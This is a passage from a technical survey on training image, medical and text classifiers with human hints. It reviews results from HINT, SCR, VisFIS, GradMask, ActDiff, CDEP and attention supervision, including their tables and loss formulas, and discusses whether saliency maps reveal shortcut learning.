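Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, ran HINT and SCR again with deliberately bad hints. Inverted hints replace each human score s by 1 − s, so that the least relevant objects count as the most relevant. Random hints give every object a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1, either once for the whole of training or afresh in every pass through the data. Each run began with a trained UpDn network and fine-tuned it on the questions that have human hints. The results for VQA-CP v2 are averages of five runs, in per cent:

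| Method and hints | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test: yes/no | Test: open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, no hints | 84.0 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 47.2 |
| HINT, human | 73.9 | 48.2 | 65.2 | 47.5 |
| HINT, inverted | 71.2 | 48.0 | 67.2 | 47.1 |
| HINT, fixed random | 72.0 | 48.1 | 66.9 | 46.9 |
| HINT, changing random | 71.9 | 48.1 | 67.1 | 46.9 |
| SCR, human | 75.9 | 49.1 | 70.3 | 48.0 |
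| SCR, inverted | 75.7 | 49.2 | 73.4 | 46.4 |
| SCR, fixed random | 70.0 | 49.1 | 74.7 | 45.1 |
| SCR, changing random | 69.6 | 49.2 | 74.7 | 45.1 |
| Penalty without hints, on 1% of questions | 78.0 | 48.9 | 69.8 | 47.8 |

Human hints raised HINT's test accuracy by 8.1 points, and random hints raised it by 8.0. Shrestha and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in overall accuracy between versions of the same method trained with different hints. The version trained with human hints and each version trained with bad hints were both right or both wrong on about 90% of the questions.

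Meanwhile, training accuracy fell by 8 to 14 points. A network that had learned to look at the right objects should still answer the training questions well, so Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the losses work as regularisation, meaning that they keep the network from fitting its training data too closely. "No" is more common than "yes" in the training set and less common in the test set. UpDn's 41.1% on yes/no questions is below chance, and anything that weakens its tendency to answer "no" will help. On the ordinary split, where that tendency is useful, training with human hints lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3% for both methods. The small gain that Selvaraju and colleagues reported on that split came from fine-tuning on the whole training set, including the questions without hints.

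To test this reading, Shrestha and colleagues devised a penalty that uses neither hints nor a saliency map. It trains the network to give every answer, including the correct one, a score of zero:

total loss = BCE(p, y) + λ × BCE(p, 0)

Here p contains the network's scores for all answers, y contains the correct scores, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual task loss for UpDn. Fine-tuning with this loss on a random 1% of the questions gave a test accuracy of 48.9%, between those of HINT and SCR.

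It is surprising that this works. Suppose that a share t of the questions that look alike to the network have a certain answer. The task loss alone is lowest when the network gives that answer a score of t, and the full loss is lowest at t/(1 + λ). Because all scores shrink by the same factor, a perfectly fitted network would still rank the answers in the same order, so its accuracy would not change. The gain must come from how brief fine-tuning disturbs an imperfectly fitted network. This agrees with Shrestha and colleagues' description of the process as forgetting, but the formula gives no reason to expect the network to use the image better.

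The control does not rule out that the human hints had some effect. In the table, SCR with human hints is 2.9 points better than SCR with random hints on open questions and 4.4 points worse on yes/no questions, and the two differences cancel in the total. Still, the penalty without hints is almost as good on open questions (47.8%), so even there the human hints added little over a cruder method.

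Human hints also raised the rank correlation between HINT's saliency maps and the human maps from 0.01 to 0.10, while fixed random hints raised it to 0.05. But in 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's, the most influential object was not among the three that people had ranked highest.

### Why bad hints could work

In an Alignment Forum roundup of papers, Quintin Pope first guessed that networks benefit from depending on fewer parts of their input, whichever parts those are. He later guessed instead that random hints reduce the size of the gradient with respect to the input and so make the network's behaviour smoother. He did not test either guess.

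HINT's formula partly supports the second guess. If the rankings are random and new in every pass, about half of all pairs are in the wrong order whatever the network does, so the average hint loss is half the sum of |αᵣ − αᵣ′| over all pairs. The network can lower this average only by making its sensitivities more similar. Even with human rankings, halving every α halves the loss, and a network whose answer doesn't depend on the image has a hint loss of zero.

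The guess doesn't fully explain the gain on VQA-CP, though. HINT's gradients concern the image, but the shortcut is in the question, so a network that became less sensitive to the image would, if anything, rely more on the question. The penalty without hints also performs just as well, even though it contains no input gradient.

The VQA-CP test is part of the answer. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, showed that the answer frequencies in its training and test sets are roughly the inverse of each other. They wrote a program that reads only the opening words of the question, ignores the image, and draws an answer at random, favouring answers that were rare in training. It beat every published method at the time on yes/no questions (83.3%) and number questions (49.3%), but scored almost zero on open questions. Researchers had also commonly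 chosen their settings by accuracy on the test set, which favours settings that happen to reverse the training frequencies.

Teney and colleagues raise another possibility, which they did not test. The questions with human attention maps match the test set's answer frequencies more closely than the full training set does, so fine-tuning on those questions could help regardless of the hints. Good and bad hints would then appear to help equally, as they did. This probably isn't the main cause. Selvaraju and colleagues' attention version differed from HINT only in what the loss compared, yet it brought no gain, and the penalty without hints worked on a random 1% of the questions. Teney and colleagues advise researchers to test the same trained network on both ordinary and shifted data, and to judge it by the open questions, which are hard to get right by guessing.

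### VisFIS and its four objectives

Ying and colleagues looked for losses that pass the control. Their method, VisFIS, adds four objectives to the task loss. In the formulas, f is the network, x the input, y the answer, e the hint and ẽ the network's saliency map. The input xₑ contains only the objects inside the hint, and xᵤ contains only those outside it.

| Objective | Loss | What it trains the network to do |
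|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | cross-entropy(f(xₑ), y) | Answer correctly from the hinted objects alone |
| Uncertainty | KL(uniform, f(xᵤ)) | Spread its confidence over all answers when those objects are missing |
| Invariance | Σ of \|ẽ\| outside the hint | Have no saliency on the other objects |
| Alignment | −cosine similarity(e, ẽ) | Have a saliency map proportional to the hint |

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For invariance and alignment, Ying and colleagues tried several kinds of saliency maps, including maps made by removing objects and measuring the effect. The plain input gradient worked best in the full combination.

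VisFIS also changed the test conditions. It had hints for nearly all of its training questions, while HINT and SCR had them for less than a tenth. The shift between training and test questions was milder than in VQA-CP, with 80% of each group of questions going to one side of the split and 20% to the other. The researchers chose their settings on unshifted validation data and, for VQA-HAT, based their main results on the open questions. Their main dataset, CLEVR-XAI, has computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, and the program that draws each scene also supplies exact masks of the relevant objects. GQA pairs photographs with machine-written questions.

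The table gives UpDn's accuracy in per cent. "Random masking" is an extra baseline without hints that also trains on copies of the input with a new random set of objects removed each time.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI, ordinary test | CLEVR-XAI, shifted test | GQA, shifted test | VQA-HAT, shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 71.4 | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Random masking | 71.7 | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
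| HINT | 71.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| SCR | 71.5 | 37.3 | 31.6 | 28.3 |
| VisFIS | 72.8 | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random hints | 69.7 | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

VisFIS beat both baselines on every dataset, on ordinary and shifted tests alike, but the whole gain disappeared when the hints were random. HINT and SCR did not significantly improve on the better baseline in any test.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Random hints made VisFIS less accurate than the network trained only on labels, so the 10.5-point gap between real and random hints on CLEVR-XAI overstates what the real ones contributed. Comparing real hints with random masking is fairer and gives a gap of 4.7 points. When Ying and colleagues randomly split CLEVR-XAI in three other ways, VisFIS gained between 2.4 and 3.4 points over training on labels alone, compared with 7.0 in the main experiment.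 With LXMERT, a larger transformer already trained on other images and text, shifted accuracy on CLEVR-XAI rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%.

### Which objectives use the hint

Ying and colleagues trained with each objective separately, and then gave the full combination random hints for one objective at a time. On CLEVR-XAI's shifted test, where labels alone score 36.8% and VisFIS 43.8%, the results were:

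| Objective | Used alone, with real hints | Full VisFIS, with random hints for this objective only |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 40.9 | 36.7 |
| Uncertainty | 38.3 | 41.9 |
| Invariance | 38.9 | 44.2 |
| Alignment | 41.6 | 39.6 |

Random hints for sufficiency erased the entire gain. They remove the same random objects from a question's image every time, so the network repeatedly trains on an answer whose evidence may be missing, which it can learn most easily by guessing from the question. Random masking removes different objects in each pass, so every object is present some of the time, and it improves accuracy. Part of the damage therefore comes from training on unanswerable questions, as well as from the loss of useful information.

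Random hints for invariance did no harm. This objective descends from Ross and colleagues' penalty on gradients outside the hint. The hint's content mattered a great deal with that penalty on Decoy MNIST, where the mask covered the shortcut. In this task the shortcut is in the wording of the question, which the penalty does not affect, so it may matter little which objects the penalty covers. Alignment, by contrast, compares saliency maps with the hint, and random hints lowered its score by 4.2 points. A loss on a saliency map can therefore use a hint's content in this task, at least on clean data and together with sufficiency training.

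The four objectives' separate gains add up to 12.5 points, but combining the objectives gains only 7.0, so their benefits partly overlap. Uncertainty and invariance, each used alone, score lower than random masking (39.1%), which needs no hints.

### Plausible maps and correct answers

The VisFIS results do not fit well with what researchers generally assume, which is that training on saliency maps improves accuracy because the network's maps come to resemble people's. Ying and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.14 between a network's accuracy and the average plausibility of its maps. The network trained with VisFIS also had less plausible maps than the network trained on labels, with a rank correlation of 0.23 against 0.29.

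They then sorted about 4 million individual predictions on CLEVR-XAI by how faithful the map was, using the tests that keep or remove the most salient objects. Where the map was faithful, about 90% of the answers with the most plausible maps were correct, compared with about 12.5% of those with the least plausible maps. Where the map was unfaithful, plausibility had almost no relation to correctness. This makes sense, since a faithful map on the wrong object means that the network used the wrong object, while an unfaithful map carries little information about what the network used. The finding is a correlation across predictions, so it does not show that making a given map more plausible would correct the answer.

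Pope thinks the result shows the need for faithful saliency methods, and he proposes a way to rank them. He would take a task in which people have marked every feature that could reveal the answer, and penalise saliency on all of them until almost none is left. The network could then stay accurate only by using the features in a way that the saliency method misses, so a more faithful method should make the network lose more accuracy.

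Ying and colleagues checked directly whether networks were "right for the right reasons" by measuring three behaviours on the ordinary test: accuracy with only the hinted objects, confidence with only the other objects, and how often the answer stays the same when the other objects change. VisFIS improved all three, but these measures did not help predict which networks would do well on the shifted test. Across networks, ordinary accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.86 with shifted accuracy. The correlation was 0.85 with the three measures added, and 0.33 with the best of them alone.

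One reason may be that a network can score well on such a measure in an unhelpful way. Training with only the uncertainty objective cut the network's confidence on irrelevant objects from 55% to 4%, but its accuracy on the hinted objects alone also fell, from 49% to 11%. The network had apparently learned to lower its confidence whenever any objects were missing.

### Weighing the control against VisFIS

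The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Shrestha and colleagues showed that the gains of HINT and SCR on VQA-CP v2 did not depend on what the hints contained. Their evidence is strong, since they tested inverted hints, two kinds of random hints and a substitute with no hints. It covers two losses, one test with reversed answer frequencies, and hints for 5–9% of the questions. Ying and colleagues confirmed the finding for HINT and SCR on a milder shift, with settings chosen without the test set. Even the regularisation gain disappeared under these conditions, which suggests that much of it came from VQA-CP v2.

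VisFIS shows that hints can help in this task when they cover most of the training data and the network also trains on inputs reduced to the hinted objects. The evidence is strongest on CLEVR-XAI, where the masks are exact. On VQA-HAT, whose hints come from people sharpening images, the gain over random masking was 1.9 points. Ying and colleagues did not run VisFIS on VQA-CP v2, and they changed the losses, the number of hints and the test at the same time, so their experiments do not show how much changing only the number of hints would have affected HINT or SCR.

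### Hints on objects that the network cannot see

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) found a simpler obstacle, which is that UpDn's input often lacks what the question asks about. UpDn receives only the object detector's output, and the detector had found and correctly described everything relevant in only 30% of the paper's GQA training questions. The usual way of attaching hints made matters worse because it marks any detected object whose box overlaps the right place, even if the detector has mislabeled a cow as something else. On average, this marked 5.4 objects per question, of which only 2.6 also matched the relevant objects in content.

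Reich and Schultz therefore described each object by word vectors for its name and attributes, so that they could read and correct the descriptions. For training, they added missing objects and fixed wrong ones. At test time, the networks used the detector's uncorrected output. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the shifted GQA test questions for which the detector had found everything relevant.

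| Hint loss | Detector's objects, hints by location | Corrected objects, hints by location | Corrected objects, hints by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| VisFIS | 57.6 | 66.4 | 68.8 |
| Attention alignment | 55.3 | 64.0 | 66.2 |
| HINT | 54.8 | 63.4 | 64.2 |
| SCR | 56.1 | 63.9 | 64.3 |

With the detector's own objects, the hint losses changed accuracy by −1.1 to +1.7 points. With corrected objects and hints, they added 1.6 to 6.3 points. More accurate hints improved all four methods by 0.4 to 2.4 points. This comparison also tests whether content matters, though less severely than random hints do. The attention loss came second, although it had failed for Selvaraju and colleagues, and Ying and colleagues had dropped it after early trials. Bad hints may have contributed as much to its earlier failure as the nature of attention weights did.

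Correcting the training inputs without any hint loss added 6.6 points, more than any hint loss added when it was then applied to the corrected objects. The correction uses the same annotations as the hints. On VQA-HAT, where image annotations are sparse and many questions require common sense, the corrections did not consistently help.

*Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich, Putze and Schultz, 2023) defined a measure of whether an answer relies on the relevant objects. VisFIS and attention alignment strongly improved this measure on VQA-HAT but did not reliably improve accuracy. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) applied the measure to the shifted tests. On VQA-CP v2, UpDn answered 14.2% of the questions correctly while relying on the relevant objects, and 36.2% correctly without relying on them. A network can also pass the other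 shifted tests the paper examined, on GQA and VQA-HAT, without relying on the relevant objects, so a higher score on any of these tests is weak evidence that a hint has taught the network where to look.

Their alternative, GQA-AUG, changes the image and keeps the question. If the answer was "cat", they change the object's description to that of a dog or a bird and ask again. Four trained networks, including UpDn and LXMERT, scored only 14–21% on the altered images, and the share of questions they answered correctly without proper grounding fell to 4–6%. When Reich and Schultz trained the same networks on corrected objects, accuracy rose to 59–64% without any hint loss or change to the answer frequencies.

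## Medical images: accuracy and maps that move separately

In medical imaging, hints and shortcuts both arise naturally. Doctors provide hints when they mark where a disease shows on a scan, and networks learn shortcuts from signs of the hospital, like the metal token in the pneumonia example. Researchers found several of these shortcuts by looking at saliency maps. In one case, the map for a chest X-ray network highlighted the patient's shoulder. Many then assumed that a network whose map covers the right anatomy will also work at a new hospital.

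In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) started from the same assumption. They trained networks to ignore everything outside a mask, then tested them under a distribution shift. On real X-rays, accuracy sometimes improved without any improvement in the saliency map, and in one case the map improved while accuracy stayed at chance.

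### Two shortcuts that reverse at test

One task was to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections, PadChest and one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In the training set, 90% of the patients with an enlarged heart came from PadChest, and 90% of the healthy ones came from the NIH. In the validation and test sets, the two collections were swapped. Every set had equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, and equal numbers from each collection.

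The other task was to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was the camera view. X-rays can pass through the chest from back to front or front to back, which changes how the lungs, shoulders and torso look. In training, 90% of the pneumonia images had one view, and in testing, 90% had the other. Both training sets were small, with 5,542 images for the heart task and 2,696 for pneumonia.

The hints differed in quality. The pneumonia images came with boxes around the affected regions. For hearts, Viviano and colleagues used a circle that excluded the image's edges, because the two collections differed most visibly far from the lungs.

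They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a random sick patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. A network that recognised only the hospital would score 0.90 on the training set. At test, it would rank a pair correctly only if the sick patient came from PadChest and the healthy one from the NIH (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), and the pair would tie if both came from the same source (2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18). Its AUC would be 0.01 + 0.18/2 = 0.10.

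### Five ways to use a mask

All the networks were 18-layer ResNets, a common convolutional design, and Viviano and colleagues compared five ways of training them with the masks. One was the Ross penalty, the gradient loss from Decoy MNIST. Another was GradMask, which several of the same researchers had proposed for small medical datasets (Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*). Its hint loss is

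λ ‖ ∂|y₁ − y₀|/∂x × (1 − m) ‖₂

where y₁ and y₀ are the network's raw scores for "sick" and "healthy", and m is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside. A pixel that raises both scores equally doesn't affect the decision, so the loss ignores it.

With two classes, the Ross penalty multiplies the gradient of y₁ − y₀ by 1 − 2p, the factor from the earlier one-input model, and squares the result. Here p is the probability of "sick". The squared factor is 0.81 when the network is 95% confident, but only 0.04 when it is 60% confident. Halving y₁ − y₀ halves the GradMask loss, but it cuts the Ross penalty to about a sixteenth when p is near 0.5. A network can therefore reduce the Ross penalty more easily than the GradMask loss by becoming less confident, which may partly explain why the two perform so differently below.

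ActDiff, which Viviano and colleagues introduced, needs no saliency map. It compares the network's internal summary of the image with and without the surroundings:

λ ‖ o(x_masked) − o(x) ‖₂

Here o is the vector from a late layer, after the network has averaged its feature maps over the image. The masked copy keeps the pixels inside the mask and shuffles those outside, in a new order each time. Shuffling destroys every shape outside the mask but keeps the overall brightness there, so ActDiff can't stop a network from using that brightness.

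The adversarial variant has the same aim. A discriminator network learns to predict from the internal vector whether the image was masked, and the main network learns to make that prediction fail. The simplest method, masked training, uses only the shuffled copies for training and whole images for testing. It resembles sufficiency training without the complete originals.

### Accuracy and overlap side by side

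To compare a map with a mask, Viviano and colleagues selected as many of the map's highest-scoring pixels as the mask contains. They then calculated intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one. A random map scores about 0.33 if the mask covers half the image and about 0.05 if it covers a tenth, so scores are comparable only within one task. They computed IoU for input gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion, which blanks out one cell of a 15 × 15 grid at a time and records how much the output changes.

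These are the results for enlarged hearts, averaged over ten runs. The overlap columns refer to the networks trained with the shortcut.

| Training | AUC, shortcut reversed | IoU, input gradient | IoU, occlusion | AUC, no shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| Masked images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
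| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Ross penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.93 |

The network trained on labels alone scored far above 0.10, so it must have used the heart as well as the hospital. GradMask and ActDiff improved both accuracy and overlap, consistent with the usual assumption. Masked training had the best accuracy, but its gradient and occlusion maps overlapped slightly less with the mask, and its average map highlighted the shoulder even more than before. Over ten runs, the accuracy gains from GradMask and masked training were only about twice their standard errors, and the gain from ActDiff was less than twice its standard error.

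The separation is much clearer for pneumonia:

| Training | AUC, shortcut reversed | IoU, input gradient | IoU, occlusion | AUC, no shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| Masked images | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Ross penalty | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

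Here the network trained on labels alone relied mostly on the view. ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, although the overlap fell on both measures. GradMask had an AUC of 0.49, which could mean that the network had learned nothing about pneumonia or that the remaining shortcut cancelled out what it had learned. GradMask's overlap was the best when measured with gradients, which its loss penalised, but no better than the baseline's when measured by occlusion, which hides parts of the image.

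The same methods behaved as expected on artificial images. The network had to tell one cross from two, and during training a small box in one of the bottom corners revealed the answer. At test time the box switched corners, and a network trained on labels alone had an AUC of 0. Across methods and runs, better overlap was associated with better accuracy. Viviano and colleagues found no such relationship in either X-ray task, and they now doubt that saliency maps can show whether a network has learned a shortcut.

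### Harm when there is no shortcut

Viviano and colleagues also trained every network on versions of the data in which disease was unrelated to hospital or view. GradMask and the Ross penalty had little effect on these versions. On the heart data, ActDiff lowered the AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 and was very unreliable, with a standard deviation of 0.20 between runs. On the pneumonia data, ActDiff and the adversarial variant both lowered the AUC by more than 0.10, and masked training reduced it to chance.

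One possible reason for the last result is that only the images with pneumonia have boxes, and a hint that exists for only one class can create a new shortcut. If the healthy images were not shuffled, or were shuffled throughout, the network could tell the classes apart by the amount of shuffling, a cue that is missing at test time.

Another oddity is that ActDiff did better on pneumonia with a reversed shortcut (0.68) than with none (0.60). A network can hardly learn more about pneumonia from skewed training data than from balanced data. However, the researchers chose the settings and decided when to stop training using validation images with the same reversed correlation as the test images. As with VQA-CP, this may have favoured networks that happened to do well on reversed data.

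The original GradMask experiments had no planted shortcut and instead tested whether the method helps a network learn from 64 to 128 scans. Simpson and colleagues reported that AUC rose on scans of the liver (0.809 to 0.836), pancreas (0.776 to 0.783) and heart (0.864 to 0.877). On brain tumours, AUC fell from 0.826 to 0.798, slightly more than the largest gain.

### Shortcuts that a mask cannot separate

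Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not occupy a separate region of the image. As with the coloured digits, a mask cannot remove a misleading feature that lies inside it or extends over the whole image. The camera view changes how the whole image looks, including the lungs, so the pixels inside a pneumonia box also carry information about the view.

This also helps to explain why accuracy can improve when the map does not. A convolutional network applies the same pattern detectors everywhere in an image, so a detector that learns a useful pattern inside the mask will also respond to similar patterns elsewhere when the network is given a whole image. The map will highlight those patterns too, and masked training does not prevent this.

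Later work supports the idea that a network can focus on the correct region and still use the wrong feature. *Mask of Truth*, a study that hid different parts of medical images, found that this could happen in a network detecting glaucoma in photographs of the eye. A radiologist who labelled chest X-rays for the study noted that one diagnosis would depend heavily on the view. The view can be a nuisance, but a doctor also needs it to interpret what is inside the box. Dembinsky and colleagues compared types of shortcut and found that training on cut-out objects helped less against a colour cast than against a patch or a background.

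Viviano and colleagues limit their conclusion to small medical datasets with large shifts, and do not rule out a stronger link between maps and accuracy elsewhere. The crude circle in the heart task is another reason for caution. It includes much more than the heart, so a map could move from the heart to the spine and still overlap the circle just as much.

### Coloured patches in skin images

Some medical shortcuts do have a clear location. The ISIC collection of skin images contains coloured patches, such as plasters, in about half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. *Interpretations are useful*, by Laura Rieger and colleagues, tested a method called contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP) on these images. A program drew the hints by dividing each image into segments and marking those whose colour differed strongly from typical light skin.

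CDEP penalises a region's contribution to the output instead of its gradient. For a group of pixels S, it splits each raw class score into two parts,

g(x) = β(x) + γ(x)

where β is the contribution of S and γ is the rest, and it calculates both parts layer by layer on the way forward through the network. The hint loss is the absolute difference between β, after conversion to a probability scale, and a target, which for a patch is zero. Training needs no second derivatives and little extra memory, and it can leave the early layers of a pretrained network fixed.

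The table shows AUC on test images, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Test images without patches | All test images |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Labels only, without the patched training images | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Ross penalty | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.94 |

CDEP scored highest on both tests, and the patches had less importance in the researchers' heatmaps. But discarding the patched training images achieved half of CDEP's gain on patch-free images and requires only knowing which images have a patch. The Ross penalty's poor result is hard to interpret because memory limits forced the researchers to use small batches and a low learning rate and prevented a wider search for good settings.

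The test also leaves out the most dangerous case, a cancer with a patch beside it, because the dataset has no such image. A network that treats a patch as a sign of harmless skin will make its worst mistake there. Removing the patches takes away the shortcut but doesn't make it point to the wrong answer, which may be why training on labels alone still did so well.

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, ran the harder test by inserting artefacts into test images of every class. They compared the Ross penalty with a loss on the network's internal activations. The activation loss requires only a yes-or-no label for whether an image contains the artefact. They used these labels to find a direction in the activations that represents the artefact, then penalised the output's sensitivity to changes along that direction.

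One experiment used heart recordings (ECGs) with noise added to the first second of one channel for patients with a thickened heart muscle. When every test recording contained the noise, a network trained without hints wrongly classified 43% of patients without the condition as having it. The Ross penalty lowered this to 32%, and the penalty on activations lowered it to 9%. Under the Ross penalty, the share of saliency on the noisy second rose from 0.48 to 0.57, even though the network made fewer of these errors. In endoscopy images with an artificial timestamp, which is easy to mask, the Ross penalty was by contrast the best method for one of the networks.

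For chest X-rays, the artefact was a change in brightness. Pahde and colleagues considered it impossible to localise and did not run the Ross penalty on it, but penalising the activations still made the network more accurate on altered images. When a shortcut has no location, a label marking its presence can be more useful than a mask.

### Recent hint methods and outside hospitals

Few recent medical papers test a hint method on patients from another hospital, but Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) do so in *GazeRIB*. They recorded the gaze of five radiologists and three trainees on the same 80 chest X-rays, and blacked out whatever each reader had not looked at. They first trained networks on these masked images, then gave them new final layers trained on the complete images. The task was to grade the severity of lung disease, simplified to normal or abnormal for two outside datasets.

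Training with gaze from all eight readers raised average AUC from 0.688 to 0.730 on one outside dataset and from 0.674 to 0.682 on the other, though the second gain was not statistically significant. Gaze from a single reader made no difference to AUC on the first dataset and lowered it to 0.660 on the second. The reader whose gaze helped most on the original hospital's images ranked last of the eight on both outside datasets, so testing on that hospital's images would have been a poor way to choose a reader.

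It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the gaze, because the baseline trained only its final layers, while every gaze version first retrained the whole network. Kittisut and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects. A network retrained in the same way on randomly placed masks would be a fairer comparison.

Other recent studies report large changes in maps but did not test the networks at another hospital. In *Learning from the Right Regions*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) trained four networks to find 14 abnormalities in chest X-rays. Each abnormality gets its own Grad-CAM map, and the hint loss is the share of strong saliency outside that abnormality's boxes. The share of all saliency inside the boxes rose from 0.05–0.14 to 0.40–0.63. Mean average precision, a measure of how well a network ranks patients with an abnormality above those without it, changed by −0.004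 to +0.069. Faruqui and Dubey trained each version only once, and all the images came from the same collection.

In *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* (2026), Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues train a discriminator to distinguish a network's maps from real lung masks, and the network learns to produce maps that the discriminator classifies as masks. They report that the maps focus more on the lungs and that the network is more robust, with training and test images from the same public database. *Divisive Decisions* (2025), another study of training on human saliency, includes chest X-rays as a baseline but uses faces and irises for its tests on shifted data.

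Training on human attention can also fail to bring a model's maps closer to that attention. *CheXthought* (2026) trained a vision-language model on the coordinates of radiologists' visual attention. On 300 new X-rays, the model's Grad-CAM maps had a correlation of −0.004 with the radiologists' attention, compared with 0.083 for a version trained without the coordinates.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested the original assumption directly, without a hint loss. They trained a convolutional network and a transformer on NIH X-rays and applied them to images from Stanford and Hanoi. For each finding a network predicted, they measured how strongly the finding's saliency map concentrated on the chest and checked whether this could separate correct predictions from false ones.

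For the convolutional network, this test had an AUC of 0.48 at the NIH, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. For the transformer, the AUC was between 0.52 and 0.54. The networks' own confidence did better everywhere, with AUCs from 0.61 to 0.69. Adding the map to a confidence-based error detector fitted on NIH data did not meaningfully improve the detector at any site, and in Hanoi it made the convolutional network's detector worse. Among NIH reports of equal confidence, those with more concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often, while in Hanoi reports with more concentrated maps were more often correct.

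Chapagai and colleagues also point out that some maps cannot provide independent evidence about a decision. Many convolutional networks compute a class score by averaging each feature map Aₖ over the image and adding up the averages with weights wₖ. The class activation map, Σₖ wₖAₖ, contains the same terms before averaging, so its mean over the image equals the class score, apart from a constant.

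## Text: highlighted words as hints

In text, a person can give a hint by highlighting the words that justify a label. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) called these highlights "rationales" and trained a classifier on them in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, ten years before Ross and colleagues published their gradient penalty. Researchers who work on text still use the term "rationales".

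### Highlights in a linear classifier

The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. One of the researchers went through 1,800 reviews and highlighted the phrases that would persuade someone to see or avoid the film, an average of 8.6 per review. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review.

For each highlighted phrase, Zaidan and colleagues made a copy of the review without it. Losing evidence should make the classifier less sure, so they required

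y × (w · x − w · v) ≥ μ

where x is the review, v is the copy, w contains the weights, μ is a margin, and y is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The classifier could break this rule at a cost. Apart from scaling, w · x − w · v is the total weight of the words that occur only in the deleted phrase, so the rule rewards saliency inside the hint. Ross and colleagues' objection to such a reward, that gradients should shrink far from the decision boundary, doesn't apply to a linear score, whose gradient is the same everywhere.

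With 1,600 training reviews, highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. When only half of the reviews had highlights, accuracy was 91.7%. The rest of the text also mattered, since a classifier trained on only the highlighted phrases did worse than one trained on everything except them.

Highlighting takes time that could go to labelling more reviews. Three of four annotators took 1.6 to 2.4 times as long to label and highlight a review as to only label it, and the fourth took 4.5 times as long. If highlighting doubles the time, 800 highlighted reviews take about as long as 1,600 reviews with labels only. Training on the 800 gave 89.3% accuracy and training on the 1,600 gave 88.5%, a difference of less than two reviews on the test set of 200. Highlighting is therefore most clearly worthwhile when there are no more texts to label.

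Annotators also disagree about what counts as evidence. In four cases, one annotator highlighted a phrase to support a positive verdict and another highlighted part of the same phrase to support a negative one. *Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008) treats highlighting as a partly random process that depends on the true weights, so the highlights are evidence about those weights.

### A loss on a transformer's attention

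With transformers, researchers could apply the highlights to attention weights. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) did this for natural language inference in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*. In this task, a network reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. Networks can often take a well-known shortcut and guess the answer from the hypothesis alone.

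Stacey and colleagues used BERT, a transformer that collects information from both sentences in a summary token and bases its answer on that token. Their loss compares the summary token's attention weights in the final layer with a hint d:

total loss = task loss + (λ/H) Σₕ Σᵢ (aₕᵢ − dᵢ)²

Here h runs over the H attention heads that receive hints, and i runs over the words and other tokens. The best λ for BERT was 1. The hints came from about 550,000 sentence pairs for which people had highlighted words and written a short explanation of the label.

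In one pair, the premise is "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and the hypothesis is "A dog is sleeping in his bed". The written explanation is that a dog cannot be sleeping while he swims. Leaving out very common words such as "a", the explanation shares "dog", "swims" and "sleeping" with the pair. "Dog" occurs in both sentences, so there are four marked words, and each gets d = 0.25. Suppose one head gives 0.4 of its attention to the final full stop, 0.2 to "bed" and 0.1 to each marked word. Its hint loss is

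4 × (0.1 − 0.25)² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.29

The derivative with respect to the score sᵢ behind each attention weight is

2aᵢ × [(aᵢ − dᵢ) − Σⱼ aⱼ(aⱼ − dⱼ)]

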